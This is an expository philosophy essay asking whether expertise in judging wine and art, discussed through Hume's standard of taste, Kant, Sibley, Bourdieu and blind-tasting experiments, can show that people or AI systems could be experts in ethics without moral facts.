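# Expertise in taste as a model for AI competence in ethics

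## The question and the ideas it needs

Expertise in taste is skill in judging wine, food, paintings, music or books. Wine judges use it to award medals, critics to review films and exhibitions, and connoisseurs to work out by eye who painted an unsigned picture. Philosophers have argued about this skill since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume described the traits that make someone a good critic. Some are interested in it because judgments of taste resemble moral judgments. Both evaluate things as well as describe them, and in both fields people disagree about whether there are facts that make such judgments correct.

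Wine is the standard example of expertise in taste. An experienced judge and a novice taste the same two wines. The judge marks one down and explains that its acidity hides the other flavours, and the novice, tasting again, may well notice this too. The judge seems to have known something the novice did not. Yet many people would say that neither wine is objectively better and that it comes down to what you like. It is easy to hold both opinions. If both are true, then skill in judging value does not depend on objective facts about value, and a person, or perhaps an AI system, could be good at ethics even if there were no moral facts.

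### The argument from taste to ethics

In steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Some judges of wine and art are experts: their verdicts are better than a novice's.
2. No independent facts settle which wines or works of art are good. ("Independent" facts are facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.)
3. So a person can be an expert at giving verdicts in a field where no independent facts settle the verdicts.
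4. Moral verdicts are like verdicts of taste in whatever respects make expertise possible.
5. So a person, or an AI system, could be an expert in ethics even if there are no independent moral facts.

The conclusion is fairly modest, because a person can accept it and still think there are moral facts, or that nobody so far has been a moral expert.

*The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement* (Kölbel 2020) argues that aesthetic judgments are judge-dependent (roughly, that whether one is correct depends partly on who is judging), then assesses a parallel case for moral judgments. This is not the usual way to defend moral expertise. As Rini describes the debate in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, people who defend philosophers' trained intuitions often compare them with the judgments of mathematicians or physicists. Almost everyone grants that there are facts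 in physics. A defence that starts from wine tasting is attractive because it would need to assume much less about moral facts.

Whether some wine judges really are experts is partly an empirical question, which blind tastings can help answer. The denial of independent facts about taste is a philosophical claim, and the comparison with ethics can be used against it, because a close likeness between the two fields does not settle which one to reason from. Hanson's *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim* challenges the common view that moral facts are easier to defend than facts about beauty. She considers five ways of justifying the difference and argues that all of them fail. If she is right, someone who is already convinced that there are moral facts has reason to believe in facts about beauty as well, which counts against step 2.

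The word "better" in step 1 also raises a problem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined a cognitive expert as someone with more true beliefs in a field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He added that the expert must have a substantial body of truths and be able to apply them to new questions. Knowing slightly more than an ignorant crowd is not enough. On this definition, a wine judge whose verdicts are neither true nor false is not an expert. Goldman did set aside people who excel at a skill, such as violinists and billiards players, from this definition, though he conceded that the boundary is not sharp. A defender of the argument might put the wine judge with the violinists. That seems only half right, because a score of 92 points, unlike a performance of a sonata, looks like a claim.

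In *Moral Expertise and Moral Understanding*, Severini bases moral expertise on understanding instead of knowledge. She argues that this understanding is non-factive, meaning that a person can have it even if what they understand is not true. If her argument works, one can describe a moral expert without assuming moral realism.

### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist can say that slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved of it. Moral anti-realism is the family of views that deny there are such facts. A.J. Ayer, an early anti-realist, held that someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false. It is as if the person had said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.

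Ayer's view is a form of noncognitivism, one of three anti-realist positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, as an atheist thinks of statements about God's love. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that they depend on us. In the encyclopedia's example, a diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that. The diamond is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was.

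These positions differ greatly in how much they need the argument from taste. Non-objectivists hardly need it. What a diamond is worth depends on people, yet a jeweller can know it better than the rest of us do, so there can be knowledge of facts that depend on people, and experts on them in Goldman's truth-linked sense. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath made a related point to Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. Constructivists hold that correct moral answers result from a procedure of reasoning, such as asking whether everyone could act on a given principle. If a person can carry out the procedure wrongly, McGrath said, then some people will presumably be better at it than others.

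Error theorists hold that there are no moral truths, and Ayer holds that moral verdicts are neither true nor false. If moral experts exist on either view, their expertise must consist in something other than true beliefs about right and wrong. The wine judge would be a useful precedent, provided that the judge's expertise also consists in something other than true beliefs.

Realism does not guarantee that moral experts exist. Facts that don't depend on us are the ones we can all be mistaken about, as the encyclopedia's entry points out. A realist could consistently think that there are moral facts and that nobody is good at finding them.

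### Description, verdict and liking

People use the word "taste" for at least three activities. A drinker can describe a wine (it smells of black pepper, it is high in alcohol), give a verdict on it (it is well made and deserves a gold medal), or like it. These often diverge. A judge may give a medal to a sweet wine she would never order, and someone may love a wine he knows is badly made.

Liking is the least mysterious of these ideas. Loeb (2003), in *Gastronomic Realism*, gives his dislike of green peppers as an example of an ordinary psychological fact. Which foods many people enjoy is an ordinary social fact. We can accept both kinds of fact without believing in independent facts about good food, and a survey of what people enjoy doesn't establish what deserves to be enjoyed.

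Description and verdict are harder to keep apart. A laboratory can confirm that a wine contains a certain compound, so a taster who detects the compound has got something right. But Food and Wine Aesthetics' *How Should We Define Tasting Expertise?* (2020) lists balance, elegance, coherence and power among the features on which critics rely, and none of these is a chemical property. The post concludes that a definition of tasting skill built only on detecting compounds is too narrow. That is fair, but it creates a problem for the argument from taste, because the narrow skill is the one that a laboratory can confirm. If the evidence for expert tasters shows only that they describe wine well, it does not support the claim that their verdicts are better, and the inference to step 3 fails.

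Ethics has the same split between description, verdict and feeling. To say that a nurse told a patient a test came back clear when it did not is to describe what she did. To say that she acted wrongly is to give a verdict. An onlooker may feel sympathy for her with or without sharing that verdict. McGrath gives the example of a student who accepts a history professor's word on which Nazi was the worst. The student takes over a moral judgment but relies on the professor's knowledge of what each man did, and McGrath calls this impure moral deference. Deference is pure when the student already has all the relevant non-moral information and still adopts the other person's verdict. An adviser with a great deal of medical or historical knowledge can therefore give better moral advice than most people without being any better at reaching moral verdicts from the same facts.

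### How to recognize an expert

How can we tell whether a judge of wine, or of conduct, is an expert? Four signs recur: the ability to notice fine differences, consistency, agreement with other judges, and reasons that others can test.

Discrimination is telling apart things that differ, and consistency is giving the same verdict when the same thing comes up again. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, the psychologists Weiss and Shanteau (2003) argued that expertise requires both, and combined them in a ratio called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. Suppose two judges each score the same three wines out of 20, twice, without knowing that the wines repeat. The first judge gives 12, 15 and 18, then 13, 16 and 19. The second gives 12, 15 and 19, then 18, 13 and 16. In its usual form, the index divides the variance between different wines by the variance between repeat scores for the same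 wine (both as mean squares). It is 36 for the steady first judge and about 0.8 for the erratic second judge.

Nobody needs to know the right scores to calculate such an index, which makes it attractive but also limits it. A judge who gave higher marks to darker wines and ignored everything else could get an excellent ratio. Weiss and Shanteau offer the index as a partial definition of expertise.

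Agreement between judges is stronger evidence than one judge's opinion only if the judges form their opinions separately, so that private quirks such as a fondness for dark wine can cancel out. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds nothing to his credibility. Credentials have the same weakness, because on Goldman's account a diploma is essentially a sign that established experts agree with the person who holds it. Wine judges who took the same courses, or moral philosophers who read the same books in graduate school, are only partly independent, and it is often hard to say how independent they are.

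When counting how many experts agree doesn't help a novice choose between them, their reasons can. Goldman separates an expert's esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess, from exoteric ones, which the novice may be able to check. Novices can more easily check the reasons given by critics of wine and art, because many of those reasons are invitations to taste or look again. When novices can't assess the reasons, they can still watch two experts argue and notice whether one always has an answer to the other's objections. Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior expertise, but warns that quick and smooth replies may show only practice in debating.

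### What an outside check adds

A group of judges could have all four signs and still be wrong. They might draw fine distinctions, judge the same thing the same way each time, agree with each other, and give reasons that persuade newcomers, all because of a shared prejudice. An outside check is evidence independent of the judges that can expose such an error, such as a label, a laboratory test, or a document.

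McGrath starts with predictions and skills that we can check for ourselves. If a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, you can go outside and see. You can identify a good cobbler by wearing the shoes, whatever the cobbler's theory of shoemaking, and a good navigator by seeing who gets you there, even if your own sense of direction is terrible. She then compares two moral philosophers, Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, whose theories lead them to different answers. We have no independent check on which of them is more reliable, because we have to use our own moral judgment to decide. A person with terrible moral judgment will therefore probably pick advisers who share it.

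McGrath regards this as a difference of degree. She thinks we have some evidence about who is reliable in ethics, and that if all moral theorists came to agree after some breakthrough, we might conclude that we could identify the experts. Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says gives us a reason to ask how the theorists came to agree.

Goldman uses eyewitnesses to illustrate an intermediate kind of check. A juror cannot compare the testimony with the crime itself, but can find out whether the witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, one can test a wine judge's palate on samples whose contents are known. Passing such a test shows that the judge has the perceptual ability the job requires, but no laboratory test can show whether sharper perception leads to better verdicts.

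### Why the question matters for AI

People already ask language models moral questions. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that many users find them efficient advisers on everyday moral matters, but denies that current models reason morally, because in Lu's view they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. The stakes would be higher if people also relied on AI systems for decisions about the long-run future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers that prospect in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, and thinks the main obstacle is that answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable". The blogger gives about a 60% chance that AIs able to answer the big moral questions correctly are possible, regardless of when they might arrive, and sketches ways of training them. Forethought also interviewed Wei Dai, a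 computer engineer who has long written on AI safety, about whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the problem of how philosophical questions get answered at all, before they can trust AIs with such matters. Bentham's Bulldog allows that there may be no moral truths to discover, and hopes that in that case capable AIs could still make as much moral progress as can be made. That hope makes sense only if some moral judgments can be better than others without being truer, which the argument from taste is supposed to establish.

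## Hume's true judges and the dispute over a standard of taste

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume tried to show that one person's verdict on a poem can be better than another's even though neither verdict is true or false. He wrote the essay in a hurry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays from a planned book, and when his publisher told him that the rest was too thin to bind and sell, he wrote this one to fill the gap. He kept correcting it for twenty years, mostly the punctuation, but never changed the argument.

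### Feelings and absurd verdicts

Hume begins with two opinions that pass for common sense. The first is that beauty is a feeling, which he calls a sentiment. At most one of a thousand different opinions about a mountain's height can be right, but a thousand people can have different feelings about the same poem without anyone being mistaken, because a feeling is not a claim about the poem. The proverb that there is no disputing about tastes expresses this view.

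The other opinion is that some verdicts are absurd. Hume's example is a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century translator of Virgil and Homer, level with John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost*. Hume thinks we would take this no more seriously than the claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He argues that we treat all tastes as equal only when the writers being compared seem close in merit.

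People also disagree more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, because praise and blame are part of what those words mean, but when critics discuss a particular book, they often find that they meant different things by the words. Hume thinks this is partly true of morals too. Homer's Ulysses, offered as a model of prudence, lies even when he has no need to, while Ulysses's son in Fénelon's French epic would sooner risk his life than lie. Both poets favour virtue. Hume therefore gives little credit to anyone for sound general precepts, since telling people to be charitable adds almost nothing to what the word "charitable" already means. If he is right, a test of moral skill has to use particular cases.

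Hume reconciles the two opinions empirically. He treats the rules of good writing as generalizations about what has pleased readers in many countries over a long time. A reader's response can still go wrong, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. We call the colour a healthy person sees in daylight a thing's real colour, even if we think colour exists only in the senses. In the same way, the responses of people in a sound state could set a standard for beauty even if beauty is a feeling. Hume then has to say what a sound state is in matters of taste, and he starts with a story about wine.

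### The key in the barrel

The story comes from *Don Quixote*, where the squire Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a barrel of wine with a high reputation. Both called it good, apart from a slight taste of leather according to one and of iron according to the other. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

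The key is an outside check, since it was in the barrel whatever anyone thought. It shows that the kinsmen correctly described something in the wine that other drinkers missed, but that each of them was only half right. Both fell short of Hume's definition of delicacy of taste, which requires organs so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they pick out every ingredient.

They also said that the wine was good and that the leather or the iron counted against it. The key confirms neither claim. Winemakers age some wines in oak partly because drinkers like the taste of the wood, so proving that a foreign flavour is present doesn't prove that it is a fault. Supertasters have more taste buds than most people and find certain foods bitter that others enjoy. Their sharper palates don't show that everyone else is wrong about the food. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, a defence of Hume,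 grants that the story lacks a link between tasting the leather and judging the quality of the wine.

Suppose a reader says that the fourth line of a poem has an extra foot and that this spoils the poem. Anyone can check the meter by counting the feet, just as anyone can check whether the poet took an image from Virgil by reading Virgil. But there is no test, like emptying the barrel in Hume's story, for whether the extra foot spoils the poem. The only evidence for that is how readers respond.

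In Hume's story of the wine tasters, a key on a leather thong, found in the barrel, proves that they tasted iron and leather. A critic has no such proof, so Hume offers the rules of art instead. The good critic gets an opponent to accept a rule, gives examples in which the opponent feels its force, and then shows that it also applies to a passage where he felt nothing. Suppose a man laughs at a speech in which the ship of state puts down roots, and agrees that clashing images are a fault. If a friend then shows him that a poem he admires has the same fault in a milder form, Hume says he must conclude that his own taste is defective.

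This is a fair argument, and it has some force because the opponent's own reactions supply the evidence. However, it tests only whether those reactions are consistent with each other. He could make them consistent by deciding that clashing images are sometimes fine. Hume has to allow this, because he says of the Italian poet Ariosto that if the supposed faults in a work turn out to please, they are not faults, and critics must give up the rule. The key would still be in the barrel if everyone came to like the taste of iron, whereas a rule of art lasts only as long as it matches how readers respond. Windsor also thinks that Hume's "must" is too strong, because a rule gives only a defeasible reason. Unnatural proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

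Ethical disputes, like disputes about taste, involve both facts that evidence can settle and judgments that it can't. Hospital records can show that a nurse told a patient something false, but not that she acted wrongly. If someone defends her, we can still argue as Hume recommends, by finding a lie that the defender condemns and asking how hers differs.

Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, though their delicacy would have been harder to prove. This is plainly true of their ability to taste leather, but less clear for a verdict on a poem, where we don't know what the equivalent of emptying the barrel would be.

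### Five traits and a joint verdict

Delicacy is one of five traits that make a true judge, and practice is another. Hume says a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses our response on a first reading, so a critic should go back to a work several times. Some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. A critic also needs comparison, because someone who has met only the crudest ballads will find beauties in them without knowing how minor they are.

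To be free from prejudice, a critic must hold no grudge against the author and must also take up the point of view that the work requires. Someone reading an ancient speech should imagine having the interests and opinions of the people the speaker had to win over. The last trait is good sense, which a critic needs to keep prejudice in check and to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. A history should instruct and a speech should persuade, and a reader who can't follow the reasoning can't tell whether they do.

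Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five traits, not a poll. Anyone who claims that training a language model on human ratings builds Hume's standard into it therefore has to say whether the raters had those traits. Scholars disagree about whether anybody has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe read the true judges as ideal figures who never disagree, while others read them as real people with preferences that they can't entirely escape. The argument from taste to ethics needs real people, because a perfect critic who has never existed might help to define a better verdict but is no precedent for an actual expert. Experiments on wine judges also provide evidence only about judges who exist.

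Hume says that whether someone is a true judge is a matter of "questions of fact, not of sentiment". We may disagree about whether a critic has read widely, reasons well, or has a quarrel with the author, but we can gather evidence about these things as we would about anything else. This is probably the most useful step in the essay for someone who thinks there can be experts without independent facts about value. Even when nobody can check a verdict, we can check the person who gives it, much as a juror can ask about a witness's eyesight. The step works only if critics who pass such checks give better verdicts, and Hume needs a separate argument for that.

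### Differences that nobody is to blame for

Hume expects some disagreement to remain even among critics who have all the traits. Some of it comes from temperament and age. A reader's favourite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty, and the historian Tacitus at fifty. We choose authors as we choose friends, and Hume thinks it pointless to look for a standard that would settle such preferences. A critic is at fault only for condemning every style except the one that suits him. Other disagreements come from custom, since it takes us some effort to feel at home in poems where princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinners.

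Hume's standard gives only a partial ranking. It places Milton above Ogilby but does not rank Ovid against Horace. Experts of this kind could be reliable about large differences in merit and still offer no guidance on many of the choices people face.

Hume does not extend this tolerance to morals. When a poet depicts cruelty without condemning it, he counts this as a real flaw in the poem. He can excuse Homer because of the age he lived in, but he can't enjoy such passages and thinks it would be improper to try. He explains that we can easily adopt the science or theology of another age while we read, but that changing our moral feelings takes a violent effort. He thinks a man who is confident in his moral standard is right to refuse.

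Confidence is weak evidence, though, because a reader who grew up among Homer's heroes would have been just as confident. Hume also cannot say that moral verdicts report facts and verdicts on poems do not, because in his theory both come from sentiment. His true judge must enter into a foreign audience's outlook on almost everything except its approval of cruelty. Anyone who wants to model a moral expert on Hume's critic has to decide whether the expert may make the same exception, and on what grounds.

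### The charge of circularity

Critics of the essay have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor quotes the standard statement of the charge, which the philosopher Peter Kivy published in 1967. According to the charge, good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are the ones who approve good works of art. If we had only these definitions, two rival schools could each call the admirers of their own favourite books true judges, and there would be no way to settle the dispute.

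Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only our ability to find the true judges, and that their verdicts might still make some things beautiful even if we never learned who the judges were. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless in practice and would leave us no reason to believe that a standard exists.

Kivy himself replied that we can identify most of the traits without mentioning good art. You can tell whether someone has good sense or is prejudiced from how they reason about a contract or a neighbour. But he thought that practice and comparison did depend on knowing which works are good. Windsor seems right to disagree even about those two. A critic needs to have studied many works of various kinds, including some bad ones, to judge how bad a poem is.

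That leaves delicacy, which is harder to test because it has two parts. A delicate critic notices small features of a work and feels the pleasure or displeasure that those features are fitted to cause. We can test whether a critic notices the features, but to test the feeling we seem to need to know already which features ought to please. Kivy suggested looking for people who are emotionally sensitive in the rest of life, on the assumption that they will be sensitive to art as well. But Hume advised such people to cultivate a taste for art as a remedy for their sorrows, which, as Windsor points out, suggests they don't already have one.

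Windsor's solution is the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. Fashion or powerful friends may make a bad poet famous for a while, but foreigners and later generations will recognize that he is bad. We can therefore find good works by looking for durable and general approval, without first identifying the true judges. From those works we derive the rules of art, which we can use to identify people of delicate taste. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's far hand is too large for its distance from the viewer, which the other had not noticed. One such remark proves little, but if the same thing happens with painting after painting, the visitor who missed the flaws should admit that the other has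 more delicate taste. The rules can't replace the judge, however, because each rule concerns a single feature and somebody has to weigh the whole picture.

This gets rid of the circle, because it defines good works without mentioning the judges. It leaves open whether lasting fame is good evidence of merit. In *Does “Great” Art Exist?*, a critique of the artistic canon, Zahrádka (2014) describes how defenders of the test cite the existence of a canon, and the all-time rankings on film sites such as Rotten Tomatoes, as signs that it works. Yet Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi with his rediscovery. Windsor replies that the test requires only lasting approval, no matter who prompted it.

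How people came to approve of a work matters if we want their approval to count as evidence. Goldman's guru had a thousand followers whose agreement added no evidence beyond his own opinion. If people admire Caravaggio because a respected critic taught them to, much of their agreement is of this kind. Hume himself describes how people of delicate taste influence others, so that their approval spreads and every convert brings about further conversions. He offers this as a reason for optimism, and it would be one if we already knew that the influential people had good taste.

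Hume thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton. The Bunyan example has aged badly, since *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than Addison's essays. Hume could accept the correction, because his standard allows later generations to overrule him. But it means that a cultivated person can feel certain of a judgment that will fail the test of time, and that we can't tell which of our own certain judgments will fail it.

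Hume's test of general approval looks worse in ethics. Many nations approved of slavery for many centuries. Hume might answer that the slaves did not approve of it, so the approval was never general. That is a good answer, but it relies on a moral view about whose approval counts.

Philosophers have also questioned the traits Hume requires of a good critic. Kivy argued that to say someone has "good sense" is partly to praise them, so Hume has only moved the question of value back a step. Nick Zangwill asks how we could know these traits make a good critic without already having some idea which verdicts are correct. Hume's answer is that everyone agrees these traits are valuable. Windsor finds exceptions, such as the American critic Clement Greenberg, who made a point of judging a painting without studying it first, and kinds of dance music that people may appreciate best when drunk. Windsor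 proposes that there are many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own standard and its own traits for a good critic.

A separate standard for each tradition is more believable than one standard for all of humanity, but it weakens the argument from taste. The moral counterpart would be an expert in, say, Confucian ethics or the ethics of a Quaker meeting, who judges well by that tradition's standards. Most people would accept that such experts exist, but their expertise would not help anyone who has to choose between the traditions.

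### Why care what the judges prefer?

In 2002, the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why the preferences of true judges, supposing they exist and we know who they are, should matter to a reader who is bored by the books they prefer and happy with the books they already have. He considered this the real problem with Hume's standard.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle 2013) sets out Levinson's view that the aesthetic value of a work is its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, the people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. What these critics enjoy is therefore a guide to the rewards art offers, and anyone who wants those rewards has a reason to develop a taste like theirs. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, a blog post that follows Levinson, treats the standard as a tool for predicting which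 works will please us most. On this account, we would consult a critic for the same reason we would consult someone who has already walked a trail.

The answer depends on whether people with trained taste get more out of art. A taster who learns to detect a slight fault in wine will enjoy fewer bottles. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to a man and his friends, but insists that a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable. A defender of Levinson could also say that an experience is valuable simply because the true judges value it. Van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, observes that this will satisfy only people who already think the judges' preferences are rational.

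Even if the rewards are real, a person might sensibly turn them down. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to perfect his taste and give him access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver is tempted but hesitates, as someone might before a journey that would take them away from close friends. Some philosophers think he risks losing his individuality. Alexander Nehamas calls a world in which everyone loves the same things a nightmare. Riggle isn't persuaded, because if everyone's love were genuine, it is hard to say what would be wrong with such a world. He thinks Oliver fears for his attachments to the particular works that have become part of his life.

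If Oliver says no, he harms nobody. A person who ignores good moral advice may harm someone else, and the reason to take the advice has little to do with how rewarding the adviser's life is. So Levinson's question is easier to answer in ethics, provided that the person asking it wants to do right. But Oliver could try Mozart for a year and judge the critic partly by how rewarding he found it, whereas nobody can test a moral adviser by enjoying the results of the advice.

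### Kant on the agreeable and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant read Hume's essay in translation and gave his own account of taste in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He separated the beautiful from the agreeable, which is whatever pleases our senses or satisfies a desire. In his example, a man who says that Canary wine is agreeable should accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. But someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone to agree.

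That expectation is puzzling, because Kant also thinks the judgment rests on a feeling of pleasure, and it isn't clear how I can demand that you feel something. Riggle explains that, on one of Kant's answers, a person who judges something beautiful is aiming at an ideal of shared sensibility, which Kant calls common sense, and claims to speak for everyone. The pleasure also has to be disinterested, meaning it doesn't depend on wanting the thing. Van der Berg reports that few philosophers of art now accept a strict version of this requirement, because it cuts art off from our desires and personal commitments.

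If Kant is right that wine is merely agreeable, a wine judge can be an expert only on what is in the glass, and the comparison with ethics would have to begin with poems and paintings instead. A defender of wine can reasonably reply that a judge may give a gold medal to a sweet wine she would never order. She expects other judges to agree with her, and by Kant's own test that makes her verdict more like a judgment of beauty than a report of what she finds agreeable.

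When we make a moral judgment, we demand that others agree, as we do when we call something beautiful. This seems to support the comparison between taste and ethics. But Kant thought that reason could justify the moral demand with a principle anyone can apply, whereas no principle can prove that a poem is beautiful. A Kantian could therefore accept every step of the argument about taste and still deny that moral verdicts are like verdicts of taste in the relevant ways.

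### Sibley's middle layer

The British philosopher Frank Sibley made a different distinction in his 1959 article *Aesthetic Concepts*. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale blue with curved sides, but Sibley argued that it takes taste, by which he meant a kind of perceptiveness, to see that the vase is graceful. No list of ordinary features guarantees that a word such as "graceful", "delicate", "balanced" or "garish" applies. One vase may be graceful because of its curve, while another with much the same curve looks flabby. A person without taste therefore couldn't learn to use "graceful" by following a rule.

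If he is right, there are qualities, such as balance, for experts to perceive between a wine's chemical contents and its final score. A taster could be good at detecting balance without claiming to know which wines are best. Ethics has words for such qualities too. It can take experience to notice that a remark is tactless or an act cowardly, even when everyone has seen and heard the same things.

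Sibley's claim is a problem for the rules of art, because it implies that no rule lets a critic infer from a vase's curve that the vase is graceful. It also revives the question of who has taste, if people with taste are simply those who can see that the vase is graceful. A colour-blind man can confirm that other people see a difference he can't by having them sort the same unmarked cards in separate rooms and checking that their piles match. We could ask people to sort vases in the same way. If they agreed, it would show that they were responding to something in the vases, though perhaps only to something their upbringing had taught them all to look for.

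### Bourdieu's objection

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys of more than a thousand people in France in the 1960s and found that taste followed education and social class. University teachers favoured Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*. In his view, people from privileged families learn the approved taste at home and at school and come to regard it as a natural gift. Their taste then marks them as superior to people who grew up without it. On this account, the true judges agree because they have similar backgrounds, and the rest of us listen to them because of their social position.

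Hume's standard is easy to criticize as the taste of a privileged class. His example of someone who would admire a crude painting is "a peasant or Indian", and the practice and comparison he requires of a true judge take books, travel and free time, which few people in 1757 had. Windsor, who defends Hume against the charge of circularity, concedes that Hume's examples of greatness all reflect Western classical taste. *Ideas as Aesthetics*, a Chicago Review essay on the critic Michael Clune's defence of judgment, describes a current version of the objection, the suspicion that telling someone to prefer *Madame Bovary* to *The Apprentice* is "an act of social domination", since taste seems to have no rational basis. Clune answers by appealing to Hume's standard.

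Bourdieu's findings don't show that the educated are wrong about Bach. Children from wealthy families probably learn more mathematics too, and that doesn't make theorems a mark of class. But anyone can check a proof, and the key in the barrel would have vindicated Sancho's kinsmen whatever their class. For a verdict on a poem we have only the judges' agreement, which shared schooling could produce just as well as shared insight. Freedom from prejudice ought to protect against this, but it is least likely to help when all the judges have the same prejudice, because none of them will notice it.

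We can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by hiding information that could trigger the prejudice, such as the artist's name or the price, and by choosing judges who grew up with different books and teachers. Wine competitions routinely hide such information by pouring from covered bottles.

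## Wine judges under blind test

In a blind tasting, tasters don't know which wine is in the glass. In a double-blind tasting, the person pouring doesn't know either, so can't give anything away. These precautions matter because people's expectations partly determine what they taste. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people liked the same wine more when they believed it cost more, and brain scans showed the same pattern. In another experiment, some drinkers learned before tasting a beer that it contained vinegar, while others learned after tasting it, just before they rated it. The first group gave lower ratings, which suggests that knowing about the vinegar changed how the beer tasted to them as well as their opinion of it.

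In some blind tests, tasters have to identify a wine or say which of several glasses holds a different one. In others, they describe the wine, for example by saying what it smells of. In competitions, judges give it a score or a medal. The label can confirm that a taster identified a wine correctly, but not that the wine deserved its gold medal. In *Wine Snobbery or Connoisseruship?*, the philosopher Barry Smith complains that the press treats these tasks as the same. He points out that doubting whether experts can tell red wine from white is very different from doubting whether anyone can rank wines at all.

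### Telling wines apart

Candidates for the title of Master of Wine taste 36 wines blind and have to work out, with reasons, such things as the grape, the region and the vintage. The examiners know which wines they poured, so they can check the answers, much as the key vindicated Sancho's kinsmen. Langford, in *Are ‘Matters of Taste’ Matters of Taste?*, cites these exams as evidence that experienced tasters have real skill. He is a philosopher who was a consultant to the liquor board of Newfoundland for 26 years, so he knows the job but is hardly neutral. The exams show that some people can identify wines far better than an untrained drinker could, but not how well the average competition judge would do, since a judge need not have passed them.

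Ordinary drinkers do badly at telling wines apart in blind tests. Goldstein and colleagues summarise a series of experiments in which Weil poured two wines into four containers, gave each taster three of them and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In one experiment the wines differed only in vintage, and the critic Robert Parker had praised one year and rated the other between average and appalling. Tasters picked the odd glass 41% of the time. In another, which compared a producer's regular and reserve bottlings, they picked it 40% of the time. In both experiments one wine cost about ten times as much as the other.

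Weil also found that the people who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the cheap wine as the expensive one. This even split shows very little about the few who could tell the wines apart, because most of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If each taster either noticed the difference or guessed, a success rate of 41% means that about 12% noticed it, because 12% plus a third of the remaining 88% comes to 41%. Nearly three quarters of the correct answers would then be guesses, and people who can't taste a difference between two wines will split evenly over which they prefer.

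### Describing what is in the glass

The most famous experiment on wine is about how tasters describe it. In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) first analysed experts' tasting notes and found that tasters mostly describe a wine's smell by naming things of the same colour as the wine, such as cherries or blackcurrants for reds and lemon or honey for whites. They then dyed a white wine red with an odourless dye and gave it to 54 tasters to smell, who described it as they would a red wine. They concluded that people discount what they smell when it conflicts with what they see.

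This experiment doesn't prove that wine experts can't tell red from white, though journalists have often retold it that way. Smith notes that the tasters only sniffed the wine. Drinking it would have given them more evidence, such as the tannins that make red wine feel dry in the mouth. Smith describes the tasters as experts, but *ODOUR* (2008), a short report in the trade press, says they were undergraduates. They also had reason to trust their eyes, because outside a laboratory a red liquid in a wine glass is usually red wine.

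The forced-choice procedure that Morrot and colleagues used also has a weakness. The taster must pick which of two glasses smells more of, for example, raspberry. If both glasses hold the same white wine, with one dyed red, a taster who smells no raspberry in either must still pick one, and can only base the choice on colour. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red wine?* (2022) criticises this method and uses ratings instead, which let the taster report that neither glass smells of raspberry.

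Hiding a wine's colour, rather than faking it, is the better way to test whether people can tell red from white by smell. *The odor of colors* tested the hypothesis that people have stable ideas of how red, white and rosé wines smell and can classify a wine without seeing it. This was about right for reds and whites, which both experts and novices could recognize, but not for rosés. So people do have the ability that the dyed wine seemed to disprove, but it isn't a mark of expertise, because novices have it too.

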